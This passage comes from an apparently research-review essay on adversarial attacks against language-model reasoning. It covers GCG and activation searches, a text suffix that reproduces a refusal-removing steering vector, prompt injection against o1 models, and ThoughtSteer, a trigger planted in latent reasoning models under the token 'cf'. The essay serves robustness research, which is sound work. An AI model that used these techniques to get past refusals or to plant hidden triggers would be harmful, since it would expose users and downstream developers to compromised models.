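According to the formula, the length of the dictated string should grow in proportion to the number of positions, and χ should be similar from model to model. Fort tested both predictions on models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, changing the activations right after the embedding layer and using random tokens as targets.

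The first prediction held up well. In Pythia 1.4B, altering one position controlled 124 output tokens, altering two controlled 262, four 511 and eight 910. When the same alteration to one position had to produce a different string in each of eight contexts, the length fell to 17 tokens per context, close to an eighth of 124.

The second held less well:

| Model | d | Tokens per position (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
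|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |

Fort's summary gives a resistance of about 16 to 25, which fits the Pythia family but not the other three models. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and d, yet their resistance differs by almost a factor of two. The number of dimensions clearly matters, but so does something else, perhaps the training data.

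These figures also depend on teacher forcing. Fort measured the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly when given the earlier target tokens, and used the length at which this share fell to half.

Such a score can be a poor guide to what a model writes on its own. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised a single embedding to make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce a passage from a book. The model predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly when given the correct earlier ones, but only 0.4% when it had to write the passage itself, because its few errors fell on the first two tokens. When they built up the target one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each stage, one embedding could make the model write an average of 1,438 tokens exactly.

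The measured resistance also depends on how hard the search is pushed. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) stored up to 160 tokens of book text in one embedding for Pythia 1.4B, with 99% accuracy as the threshold for success. Tarasov and colleagues reached similar accuracy with 512 tokens for the same model and book collection, presumably through better optimisation. Fort stopped after 300 steps, so his values of χ are best read as upper limits.

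Kuratov and colleagues still agree with Fort on the main point. The amount of text they could store grew almost in proportion to the number of embeddings. With Llama 3.2 1B, 16 embeddings held 7,168 tokens. They found that the limit depends more on how unpredictable the text is than on its length. The same model could store 512 tokens of a book in one embedding but only 316 tokens of random words, because it can predict part of the book without the embedding.

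**Tokens compared with activations.** Fort ran the text version of his test only on Pythia 70M. His search, unlike GCG, tried every token in the vocabulary at one position, kept the best, then moved to the next. It took about 12 input tokens to dictate one output token and 33 to dictate four. Fort puts the overall rate at about eight input tokens per output token, compared with 1/24 of a position per output token when he changed activations.

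Activations were therefore about 200 times as powerful per position. Counting bits alone predicts a factor of 525, but each bit of text gives the attacker more control than each bit of an activation (the resistance is 8.3 for text and 21.7 for activations). Fort suggests that this is because models learn from tokens and never see arbitrary vectors in training. The true gap may be smaller still, because a search that fixes one token at a time can miss better combinations.

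This supports the simple explanation that activation searches succeed so much more easily because activations have far more capacity than text. It is much weaker evidence about how easily reasoning breaks. Forcing the model to output a particular token takes 15.6 bits, but a tester who wants any answer except 95 only has to rule out one token in 50,000, which takes about 0.00003 bits. By this count, a single input token has far more capacity than it needs to make the model get the sum wrong, but whether any token does so depends on the model.

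An embedding optimised to dictate a model's text may also bypass its reasoning. When Tarasov and colleagues put one of their optimised embeddings in front of the passage it encoded, models did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions and failed almost completely when they had to write out their answers, even though they could still read the original passage. Blocking attention to the embedding in the early layers restored their performance. Because such a vector disrupts the model so broadly, the errors it causes aren't evidence of a weak step in the model's arithmetic.

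### Can text reproduce a chosen activation change?

A tester who has found a damaging δ could also look for text that has the same effect inside the model. Akar's thesis tests this idea, but the behaviors it targets are answering in German and complying with harmful requests, not reasoning errors.

For each behaviour, Akar first computed a steering vector, a direction in the activations that pushes the model towards it. For German, this was the average difference between activations on German and English versions of the same exchanges. Akar then added the vector in four layers, at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply, and recorded the resulting activations as targets. Finally, GCG looked for a 20-token suffix that minimised

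L(s) = Σ ‖a(s) − t‖²

where a(s) is the activation that the question produces with suffix s, t is the target, and the sum runs over the four layers and all the formatting tokens. The search itself was unchanged. Only the loss was different.

This worked well for German. On Gemma 2 2B, the suffixes produced German answers to 87% of 30 questions, compared with 90% for adding the vector directly. The rates for three other small models were between 97% and 100%. Ordinary GCG, which targeted a fixed German opening sentence, reached only 37% on Gemma, although Akar tried just one such sentence.

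The effect on refusals was harder to reproduce with text. Adding the vector directly made Gemma give harmful answers to 50% of 22 requests, according to an automated judge, compared with 27% for the suffixes. The suffixes removed the usual refusal phrases in 91% of cases, but Gemma often still didn't provide what the request asked for.

In the runs that trained one suffix on many questions, the distance to the target activations fell quickly, then barely changed after about 100 of the 250 steps. Akar also let the search use free embeddings instead of tokens, which brought the activations closer to the targets than any text did. With a weaker German vector on Gemma, free embeddings produced German in 97% of cases and text did in 53%, so restricting the search to real tokens lowered the success rate by 44 percentage points.

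But a closer match didn't always mean a stronger effect. In one variant, a larger model rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search. The share of new questions that Gemma answered in German rose from 73% to 97%, while the final distance to the target hardly changed. Some suffixes came close to the refusal targets but failed to produce harmful answers.

The suffixes probably influenced the model in other ways too. Akar measured the activation change that each German suffix caused at the formatting tokens, then removed the suffix and added the change directly. This gave German answers in only 50% of cases, or 63% at double strength. With the suffix present, the model can also attend to it while writing, and adding the activation change doesn't reproduce that effect.

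Answering in German is an easy target for this kind of search, because a prompt can just ask for it. No known prompt has the same effect as a δ that makes a model compute 6 + 9 as 16, and Akar's weaker results for refusals suggest that such a prompt may be hard to find.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt exactly reproduces the activations that a typical steering vector creates. This is because a model accepts only a countable set of prompts, whose activations are isolated points in a continuous space. The proof does not show how close a prompt can come, or whether unreachable activations matter in ordinary use.

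### Typing errors in maths problems

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies a gradient-based text search to reasoning. The search is limited to typing mistakes: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, leaving one out or adding a space.

At each step, their search uses gradients to find the most influential words in the question. It creates a batch of versions with a random typo in one of those words, runs the model on each and keeps the version with the lowest loss. Unlike GCG, which uses the gradient to suggest both the position and the new token, this search uses it only to suggest where to put the typo, so it doesn't need an estimate for each possible typo.

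On the GSM8K maths problems, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 38.6% after one chosen typing error, 27.1% after four and 19.2% after eight. With four random errors, it was 39.2%. Random errors did not reduce Gemma 7B's accuracy, but four chosen ones reduced it from 39.9% to 29.8%. In one example, changing "year" to "yar" and "has" to "haas" led a model to confuse the number of novels someone had written this year with the number from last year.

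The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to the gradient. The random errors were a single draw, while the search tested a batch of candidates at every step and kept the best. A fairer control would pick words at random and test just as many candidates.

The loss was also an odd choice for a study of reasoning. Gan and colleagues made the sentence "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question" more likely, because it fits any problem. Accuracy falls whether a model gives up or makes a mistake in its working, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two.

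The errors chosen for Mistral also lowered the accuracy of models that weren't used in the search. With four edits, Vicuna 33B fell from 38.2% to 26.4% on the same problems, and the June 2023 version of ChatGPT fell from 72% to 58% with eight edits.

These models are several generations old, and their accuracy on grade-school problems was low to begin with. Golsefid's stronger models mostly withstood typing errors, but nobody had optimised those errors against them. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) has since studied robustness to typing errors in several languages.

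## What happens when reasoning models are searched this way?

Gan and colleagues limited their search to typing errors. Chen and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, searched for prefixes of three or five tokens and allowed any tokens in them. They ran GCG on five latent reasoning models and two models that write out their reasoning. They used a sample of 300 problems from GSM8K and 100 each from SVAMP and MultiArith, two other sets of arithmetic word problems.

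The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent, averaged over three runs of the search:

| Model | Reasoning | No prefix | 3 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | latent | 56.00 | 7.78 | 3.89 |
| SIM-CoT | latent | 42.67 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| PCCoT | latent | 48.33 | 2.67 | 1.11 |
| CoLaR | latent | 27.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| RoT | latent | 24.33 | 8.00 | 4.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | written | 40.67 | 30.22 | 25.33 |
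| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | written | 77.33 | 60.67 | 61.44 |

Two of the latent models have direct counterparts in the table, because CODI builds on Llama 3.2 1B and CoLaR builds on the DeepSeek model. SIM-CoT and PCCoT build on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and RoT builds on a 2-billion-parameter model that also handles images.

The contrast is greatest on MultiArith, where CODI and the DeepSeek model both solved 98% of the problems without a prefix. With a five-token prefix, CODI solved 7% and the DeepSeek model solved 95%.

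Chen and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3.5-4B, check whether the prefixes found for the latent models changed the correct answers. It flagged at most 2% of the three-token prefixes on any dataset and none of the five-token ones. Unless it missed nearly all the prefixes that changed the answer, such changes can't explain drops of this size.

### Stray numbers

Many of the damaging prefixes contained numbers. On GSM8K, 70% of the five-token prefixes for CODI did, compared with 1% of those for Llama 3.2.

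Chen and colleagues repeated the search on CODI using only tokens without numbers to find out how much the numbers mattered. Accuracy fell from 56% to 26%, compared with 7.78% with the whole vocabulary. The 7.78% figure matches the three-token result in the table, so the restricted prefixes were presumably three tokens long too. Numbers make up a small part of the vocabulary, so having fewer tokens available is unlikely to account for the difference.

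CODI therefore seems to have a specific weakness to irrelevant numbers, but this explains only part of its drop in accuracy. The restricted prefixes still reduce its accuracy by more than half.

One example suggests how numbers in a prefix cause errors. For a problem about library fines of 50 cents a book, Chen and colleagues converted CODI's latent vectors back into the tokens they most resembled. The vectors looked much the same with a non-numerical prefix as with no prefix. With a numerical prefix, the first vector's closest tokens were 467, 466 and 477. CODI had apparently used the prefix's number in its calculation, though one example can't show how often this happens.

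### Where the reasoning breaks

The prefix could cause a wrong answer by disrupting the reasoning steps or by affecting the answer more directly, since the model can still attend to the question when it answers. To distinguish these effects, Chen and colleagues had the model answer the altered question using its reasoning from the original question, and the original question using its reasoning from the altered one. For comparison, they ran the same test on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model whose written reasoning is easy to cut out and replace.

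In this table, "altered reasoning" is what the model produced from the altered question. The figures are again accuracy in percent:

| Model | Original question, original reasoning | Original question, altered reasoning | Altered question, original reasoning | Altered question, altered reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (written) | 70.67 | 35.33 | 70.33 | 32.33 |
| CoLaR | 27.33 | 1.00 | 25.33 | 0.00 |
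| CODI | 56.00 | 33.00 | 25.67 | 2.67 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67 | 10.67 | 23.67 | 0.67 |
| PCCoT | 48.33 | 25.00 | 30.33 | 0.33 |
| RoT | 24.33 | 23.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

CoLaR's answers depend on its latent reasoning. Altering the reasoning makes the answers wrong even when the question is unchanged, and restoring the original reasoning corrects nearly all of them when the question has been altered. The attack on CoLaR therefore works by changing its reasoning.

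RoT behaves in the opposite way. Its accuracy hardly changes when it receives altered reasoning, and the original reasoning doesn't help once the question is altered. The latent vectors have almost no influence on the answer, so the drop in accuracy from 24% to 4% with a five-token prefix doesn't show that the latent reasoning is fragile.

Altering either the reasoning or the question hurts performance in CODI, SIM-CoT and PCCoT. CODI loses 23 percentage points when only the reasoning is altered and 30 when only the question is.

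Qwen3-0.6B resembles CoLaR. It recovers completely when its original reasoning is restored, even though the question is still altered. The model may simply have copied the answer, since a written solution normally ends by stating it. Still, the mistake must arise while the model is writing its steps, because the original steps wouldn't have prevented a mistake that arose afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far the latent vectors moved, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way. On GSM8K, the vectors produced with optimised prefixes had a similarity to the originals of 0.89 for CoLaR and 0.76 for CODI. CoLaR's vectors moved less, yet altering them made nearly all its correct answers wrong, while altering CODI's did so for fewer than half. The distance moved is therefore a poor predictor of the damage, as one would expect if some directions matter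 far more than others. RoT's vectors had a similarity of 0.84 even between unrelated questions, so they carry little information about which question the model is answering.

The image models failed more thoroughly, and the results are less informative about reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested three latent models, LVR, Monet and SkiLa, along with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the written-reasoning model all three are based on. Across three benchmarks, tiny pixel changes reduced accuracy to between 0.3% and 11% for the latent models and between 9% and 18% for the written-reasoning model.

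Replacing LVR's latent vectors with zeros did not change its 72% accuracy on one benchmark. On the altered images, its accuracy stayed at zero even when it was given the original vectors. The attack must therefore bypass the latent reasoning, at least in this model.

### Sturdier reasoning or a weaker search?

In the text results, models that write out their reasoning look much more robust than models that reason latently. But the comparison is fair only if the search worked equally well against both, and there are reasons to doubt that it did.

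Chen and colleagues published their gradient code for the latent models. It works backwards from the scores at the answer position, through every latent step, to the prefix. They do not describe the corresponding calculation for the models that write out their reasoning, or state how many rounds of search they ran on those models.

If the loss scored an answer given straight after the question, or used teacher forcing with a correct solution, the gradient would carry little information about how to cause a mistake in the reasoning steps.

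Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) aimed GCG at the opening words of the reasoning rather than at the answer that follows it, because the reasoning can exceed 1,000 tokens. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) searched for text that makes models reason for longer, and found that success depended heavily on how the target text was constructed.

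Chen and colleagues also put 30 irrelevant facts, such as "A bicycle has 2 wheels", in front of every problem, one at a time. The facts were the same for all models and were chosen without gradients. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 kept 73% of its correct answers after the average fact. After the optimised three-token prefixes, its accuracy was 74% of the original. So searching for a prefix tailored to each problem did no more damage here than adding an ordinary irrelevant sentence.

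The search was much more effective against CODI, which kept 64% of its correct answers after the average fact but only 14% of its accuracy after the three-token prefixes. For both written-reasoning models, these two figures are within 8 percentage points of each other on all three datasets. The facts are longer than three tokens, which may partly explain the small gap, and five-token prefixes reduced Llama's accuracy further, to 62% of the original. Even so, the search probably isn't finding the worst prefixes for these models, because the ones it finds are barely more harmful than an average fact.

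The facts also allow a comparison between models that doesn't depend on any loss. The latent-reasoning models still did worse, though by very different amounts. CoLaR kept 32% of its correct answers on GSM8K and its DeepSeek counterpart kept 86%, while the gap between CODI and Llama was only 9 points. The written-reasoning models again did much better when a problem counted as solved only if the model got it right after each of the 30 facts.

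The image experiments show how much difference the strength of the search can make. Chen and colleagues attacked LVR without gradients, by making random changes to the image and keeping those that lowered the probability of the correct answer. After 300 queries, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 71% to 49%. With gradients, it fell to 3% within 50 steps.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, tested directly how the loss affects written reasoning. They altered images to mislead LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. When LLaVA answered one set of multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, the attack cut its accuracy from 92% to 0.7%. When LLaVA wrote out its reasoning and the attack targeted only the letter of the final answer, accuracy was 36%. Adding a term to the loss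 that rewarded skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy to 12%.

A better loss therefore removed about two-thirds of the protection that reasoning had seemed to give LLaVA. The rest may be real, since models prompted to reason did better under this attack than models that answered directly in all eight combinations of model and dataset. But the comparison favours them a little, because Wang and colleagues used only questions that the models had answered correctly with reasoning. Targeting the reasoning as well as the answer didn't always strengthen the attack. When they tried to distort LLaVA's reasoning instead of suppressing it, accuracy fell only to 22%, and with another model, MiniGPT4, distorting the reasoning was less effective than attacking the answer alone.

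Comparing CODI with Llama is also difficult because they differ in more than the form of their reasoning. CODI's extra training raised its accuracy on GSM8K from Llama's 41% to 56%, and it may also have made the model depend on the usual layout of such problems. A fairer test would train one model twice on the same problems, once to reason in writing and once in vectors. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt such a pair from GPT-2, following Hao and colleagues' method, and measured 42% accuracy on GSM8K for written reasoning and 34% for latent reasoning, but they did not test how prefixes affect either version.

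The latent models in Chen and colleagues' study are probably more fragile than their written-reasoning counterparts, since the fixed facts and the search both point to this. The size of the gap is less certain, because a stronger search against the written-reasoning models, such as one that learns from their own sampled answers as Geisler and colleagues' does, could narrow it considerably.

### Changing the reasoning vectors directly

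A prefix can affect a model's reasoning only through the question. Zhang and colleagues intervened in the reasoning itself and found the latent vectors much harder to exploit than written reasoning, which seems at first to contradict Chen and colleagues' results.

The researchers used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to search for small changes that make harmful requests register as harmless. They had trained the models on logic puzzles to reason either in writing or in five latent vectors. GPT-4o judged whether each response had changed as intended.

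In Llama 2 7B, the method worked in 58% of cases when changing the written reasoning and in none when changing the latent vectors. Changing the written reasoning also worked more often in the other models, by a wide margin in Llama 3 8B and a negligible one in Qwen 2.5 7B. The rates in Falcon 3 7B were 12% and zero, but the zero means little because the method hardly worked on that model. Changing every token Falcon generated succeeded in only 9% of cases, compared with 100% for the other three models.

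In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to give the models' opinions a happy tone. Changing the written reasoning produced the intended tone in 47% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. Changing the latent vectors produced it in 4% to 18%, about the same as with no change.

Neither experiment concerns correct reasoning, but a third, which used no gradients, comes closer. It took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and paired each question with the reasoning the model had produced for a different one. With written reasoning, accuracy fell from between 63% and 75% to between 24% and 43%. With latent reasoning, no model's accuracy fell by more than 3.4 percentage points, and Llama 3 8B's did not fall at all.

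Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent vectors are placeholders and that the underlying model solves the problems without them. This would also explain why perturbing the vectors has so little effect. If a model doesn't use a vector, its answers won't change when the vector does, so this stability is not evidence that the model is robust. RoT shows this most clearly, since its latent vectors barely affect its answers but adding three tokens before the question reduces its accuracy by two-thirds.

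The conclusion is too strong if applied to latent reasoning in general. The models had learned to use their latent vectors on logic puzzles, but were tested on harmful requests and exam questions, many of which a model can answer from memory. Written reasoning about another question can also push the model towards a particular wrong option, while a misplaced vector may not. The training had also damaged at least one of the models. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns text a lower probability. The latent version of Llama 3 8B scored 238, compared with 11 for the ordinary version.

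Dilgren and Wiegreffe's *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* also found that Coconut and CODI often don't need their latent vectors, particularly for logic problems. On arithmetic, however, Chen and colleagues' swaps show that CODI relies on its vectors considerably and CoLaR almost completely. A low success rate against latent vectors is therefore hard to interpret without first checking whether the answer depends on them for that model and task.

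Zhang and colleagues also argue that latent reasoning encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B in Coconut's style on exam questions where option C was correct 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of its wrong answers were then C, compared with roughly 30% after training on balanced questions. But they didn't train a written-reasoning model on the same biased questions, and such a model might have learned the same shortcut.

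### Does longer reasoning protect?

If writing out its steps helps a model recover from a misleading input, writing more steps might help more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* on o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. They gave the models sums, multiplications and competition problems, along with a marked passage that the models were supposed to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that passage to try to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7.

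One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour the attacker wanted. Longer passages worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose at first, because models that reasoned very little sometimes failed to carry out the multiplication by 7 that the attacker wanted.

Zaremba and colleagues also ran a gradient search, which they could do because OpenAI has the weights. They replaced the text in the marked passage with free embeddings, optimised these on one set of problems, and tested them on others. When the embeddings' norm was unlimited, some grew to more than 1,000 times the normal size, and attacks using a handful of them succeeded almost every time. When the norm was capped at that of an average token's embedding, more reasoning made the attack less successful, although it still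 worked quite often with enough embeddings.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to a gradient search on a large reasoning model, but its loss had the weakness of teacher forcing. Zaremba and colleagues sampled solutions from the model, and their search made each solution, followed by the wrong answer, more likely. Most of those solutions presumably led to the right answer, so the search rewarded a sudden wrong ending more than a mistake in the working. A longer solution contains more text pointing to the right answer, which may make that ending harder to produce. Some of the benefit of longer reasoning could therefore come from the search getting worse as the reasoning gets longer. Zaremba and colleagues say they are less confident that the capped attack is as strong as it could be.

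Their task also differs from fragile arithmetic, where a model confused by a stray number has no rule telling it what to ignore. In their task, the model has to recognize that an instruction comes from a passage it should ignore, and time to think helps with that. In one transcript, the model raises 42 as a possible answer, restates the rule about the marked passage, and then calculates 66 × 53 correctly.

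Longer reasoning didn't help in every case. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which left it more open to attack. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the typical case. They suspect the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping". The attack may also have already confused the model in those cases, and that confusion may have caused the long reasoning.

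Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that the benefit can reverse. They tested 12 open reasoning models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and directly controlled the length of the reasoning. If a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the limit, they made it answer.

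Longer reasoning mostly improved the models' final answers. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% of the time with 16,000. It also got better at not revealing a secret contained in its prompt. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. These results don't conflict with those of Zaremba and colleagues.

The reversal appears when Wu and colleagues score the reasoning text itself and count a failure if it contains the unwanted content anywhere. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer.

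Their explanation is a short calculation. If every token has at least a probability p of being a harmful one, then the probability that a chain of L tokens contains at least one is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It can only go up as the chain gets longer, because nothing the model writes later can remove a token from the record. The counting method therefore determines the direction of the result. Even the o1 transcript about 66 × 53 might count as a failure, since the model discusses the planted answer before rejecting it.

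How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer says. But an attacker who wants a wrong answer to a sum gains nothing if the model mentions it but doesn't give it as the final answer, and Wu and colleagues accept that the reversal matters less in practice for planted instructions. An exception is a model that can act while it reasons, because a later correction can't undo a call it has already made. In a simulation where models could call outside software while reasoning, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

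The evidence suggests that longer reasoning helps prevent wrong answers under some conditions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) followed up Zaremba and colleagues' work and found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attacked inputs resemble its training data. Even without an attacker, longer reasoning can do harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines cases where further reasoning makes answers worse, and cites earlier evidence that models sometimes reach a correct answer and then change it to a wrong one. Neither Zaremba and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues searched for small changes to an ordinary maths problem at different reasoning lengths, the experiment that would settle whether longer reasoning is less fragile.

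### Models trained to fail

Some of the most dramatic results come from attackers who also train the model. *TIDES* makes small changes to a model's activations during reasoning and trains the model further, so that it performs worse the longer it reasons. With Parekh's method, ThoughtSteer, an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a latent reasoning model and then publishes the model for others to use. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes, and in Parekh's tests the trigger still worked after 25 further rounds of training on clean data.

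This is a different threat from the one Chen and colleagues studied. Their search looks for unintended weaknesses in a model as its developers left it. ThoughtSteer's near-perfect success rate measures how well an attacker can build a weakness in, not how often ordinary training produces one.

A tester who searches a downloaded model and finds one short string that breaks nearly every answer may not be able to tell whether it is an accident of training or something an attacker put there. The attacker stores Parekh's trigger, for example, in the model's embedding table under an ordinary token, "cf", so anyone can set it off by typing those two letters.

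## Can the reasoning break while the answer stays right?

The searches described so far are mostly designed to make the final answer wrong. Others are designed to break a model's reasoning while keeping the answer correct.

Before chatbots were common, *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) searched for inputs that made a model contradict its own explanations, for example by stating both that an image contains a dog and that it doesn't. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) inserted words that changed which parts of a text a model picked out as its reasons without changing its prediction.

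*Misaligning Reasoning with Answers* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to chains of thought with a search called MATCHA. The revised version, *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2026), presents the search as a test of the "decoupling hypothesis", which holds that correct answers often hide fragile explanations that played no part in producing them. In the paper's tests, the model answers first and explains afterwards.

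### One loss for the reasoning, one for the answer

MATCHA starts from a question that the model answers correctly. It records the probabilities p that the model assigned at each position of its response, and compares them with the probabilities p′ at the same positions after a change to the question. The measure of difference is cross-entropy, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

−Σᵥ p(v) log p′(v)

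The cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities haven't changed. If the model originally gave "5" a probability of 90% and "6" a probability of 10%, the cross-entropy is 0.33 with no change, 0.69 if both move to 50%, and 2.08 if they swap.

L_c is the cross-entropy over the reasoning, and L_a is the cross-entropy over everything up to the end of the answer. The search tries to maximise

L = L_c − λL_a

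so it gains by moving the reasoning away from the original and loses by moving the answer. The weight λ is the number of tokens in the reasoning divided by the number before it. Jiang and colleagues intend it to give each token equal importance.

L_a seems to do little to keep the answer from changing. The prompt includes six or eight worked examples, so suppose that 900 tokens come before 60 tokens of reasoning, which makes λ about 0.07. Each answer token then counts 1/15 as much as a reasoning token if the losses are sums, and 1/225 as much if they are averages. When Jiang and colleagues dropped L_a, the share of answers that went wrong hardly changed.

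L_c, like Gu and colleagues' loss, also rewards harmless rewording, so MATCHA needs a separate judge to decide whether the new reasoning is wrong.

### Changing tokens or embeddings

The token version of the search works as follows:

1. Insert random tokens at random places in the question, adding 20% to its length.
2. Let the model answer the new question. Stop if the answer is wrong, which counts as a failed attack, or if the judge finds the reasoning wrong, which counts as a success.
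3. Otherwise, use the gradient to choose the inserted tokens that most need replacing: a quarter of them on GSM8K and half on the other datasets.
4. Use the gradient again to choose a replacement for each one.
5. Ask a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whether the question would still mean the same, and reject the replacement if not.
6. After five rounds of steps 3 to 5, let the model answer again and judge the result.

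The published formulas for steps 3 and 4 conflict. Both use the gradient of −L and pick the token with the highest value. This is right for choosing which token to remove, because removing it should raise L, but for choosing the replacement it picks the token that should lower L the most. Testing candidates, as GCG does, would reveal such a mistake, but MATCHA's published algorithm takes the first replacement that preserves the meaning. The formula may contain a misprint. If the code uses the formula as printed, the gradient steers the replacements in the wrong direction.

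The embedding version keeps the tokens unchanged and adds small vectors to the question's embeddings. It takes five sign steps and clips each entry's total change to a limit ε, which is 2% for SingleEq, 0.5% for GSM8K and 3% for StrategyQA. These changes are small enough that each embedding still corresponds to the same token.

### How often it works

Jiang and colleagues tested five open models on 508 one-step maths problems from SingleEq, 1,319 multi-step problems from GSM8K, and 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require everyday knowledge. The table gives the success rate, which is the percentage of questions the model first answered correctly where its answer stayed right but the judge found its reasoning wrong.

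| Model | Tokens: SingleEq | Tokens: GSM8K | Tokens: StrategyQA | Embeddings: SingleEq | Embeddings: GSM8K | Embeddings: StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2 | 14.7 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 10.8 | 29.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.6 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.2 | 9.1 | 18.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 33.1 |

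On average, both the token and embedding versions broke the reasoning while leaving the answer right about 10% of the time. Wrong answers were far more common, at 42% for tokens and 44% for embeddings, and they outnumbered successes in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and method. So the answers were not especially robust, although the revised paper's title suggests they were.

The GSM8K figures are also based on few cases. Without reasoning first, the models solved only 10% to 25% of the problems (Mistral 7B solved 43.7% in Gan and colleagues' study of typing errors), so the token success rates correspond to 13 to 31 problems per model.

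Jiang and colleagues conclude that multi-step and commonsense questions are more vulnerable than one-step maths. The token results support this for multi-step maths, as the attack succeeded more often on GSM8K than on SingleEq for all five models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the perturbations disrupt intermediate steps. However, longer questions also receive more inserted tokens, and a model that answers a hard problem without showing its working may have guessed and have no sound derivation to give.

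Chance is another explanation for the commonsense results. The three highest success rates in the table, all for embeddings on StrategyQA, come from models whose answers were right only 42% to 51% of the time after the perturbation. Random guessing would score about the same on yes-or-no questions. In one example, Llama 3 8B gives a correct "no" and then repeats "is a joke" until its output ends. The perturbation had probably disabled the model, and the answer was right by luck. StrategyQA also had the largest ε, six times that of GSM8K, because Jiang and colleagues chose each ε for its success rate on Llama 3 8B.

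**Random tokens and GCG.** Jiang and colleagues compared MATCHA with simpler methods on Llama 3 8B and GSM8K. The figures are percentages of the problems that the model first got right:

| Method | Answer and reasoning right | Answer right, reasoning wrong | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens only | 49.1 | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| GCG suffix | 65.4 | 12.7 | 21.9 |
| MATCHA, random positions | 36.0 | 12.2 | 51.8 |
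| MATCHA without L_a | 41.5 | 13.0 | 45.5 |
| MATCHA | 39.0 | 14.7 | 46.3 |

Random insertion alone achieves about two-thirds of MATCHA's success rate. The gradient steps add the remaining 4.7 percentage points, or about ten problems. In a separate test on 400 problems, taking more steps didn't help. The success rate was 16.2% after five steps and 15.2% after fifteen, which suggests the gradient was not guiding the search well.

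MATCHA's lead over GCG is within the variation that Jiang and colleagues report. They also gave GCG only five steps, enough to change at most five tokens, while Akar's searches ran for 250 steps. GCG's suffix leaves the question intact, which may be why GCG caused fewer than half as many wrong answers.

**Transfer to GPT models.** Jiang and colleagues also tested the successful token examples on two closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and described the transfer rates as "non-trivial". In the revised version, they note that StrategyQA examples transferred well to GPT-3.5 Turbo but much less well to GPT-4o. Both models chose their tokens partly at random, and the study describes no control test with the original questions, so some of the faulty explanations might have appeared with those questions too. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the judge, so it evaluated its own output.

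### What answering first can show

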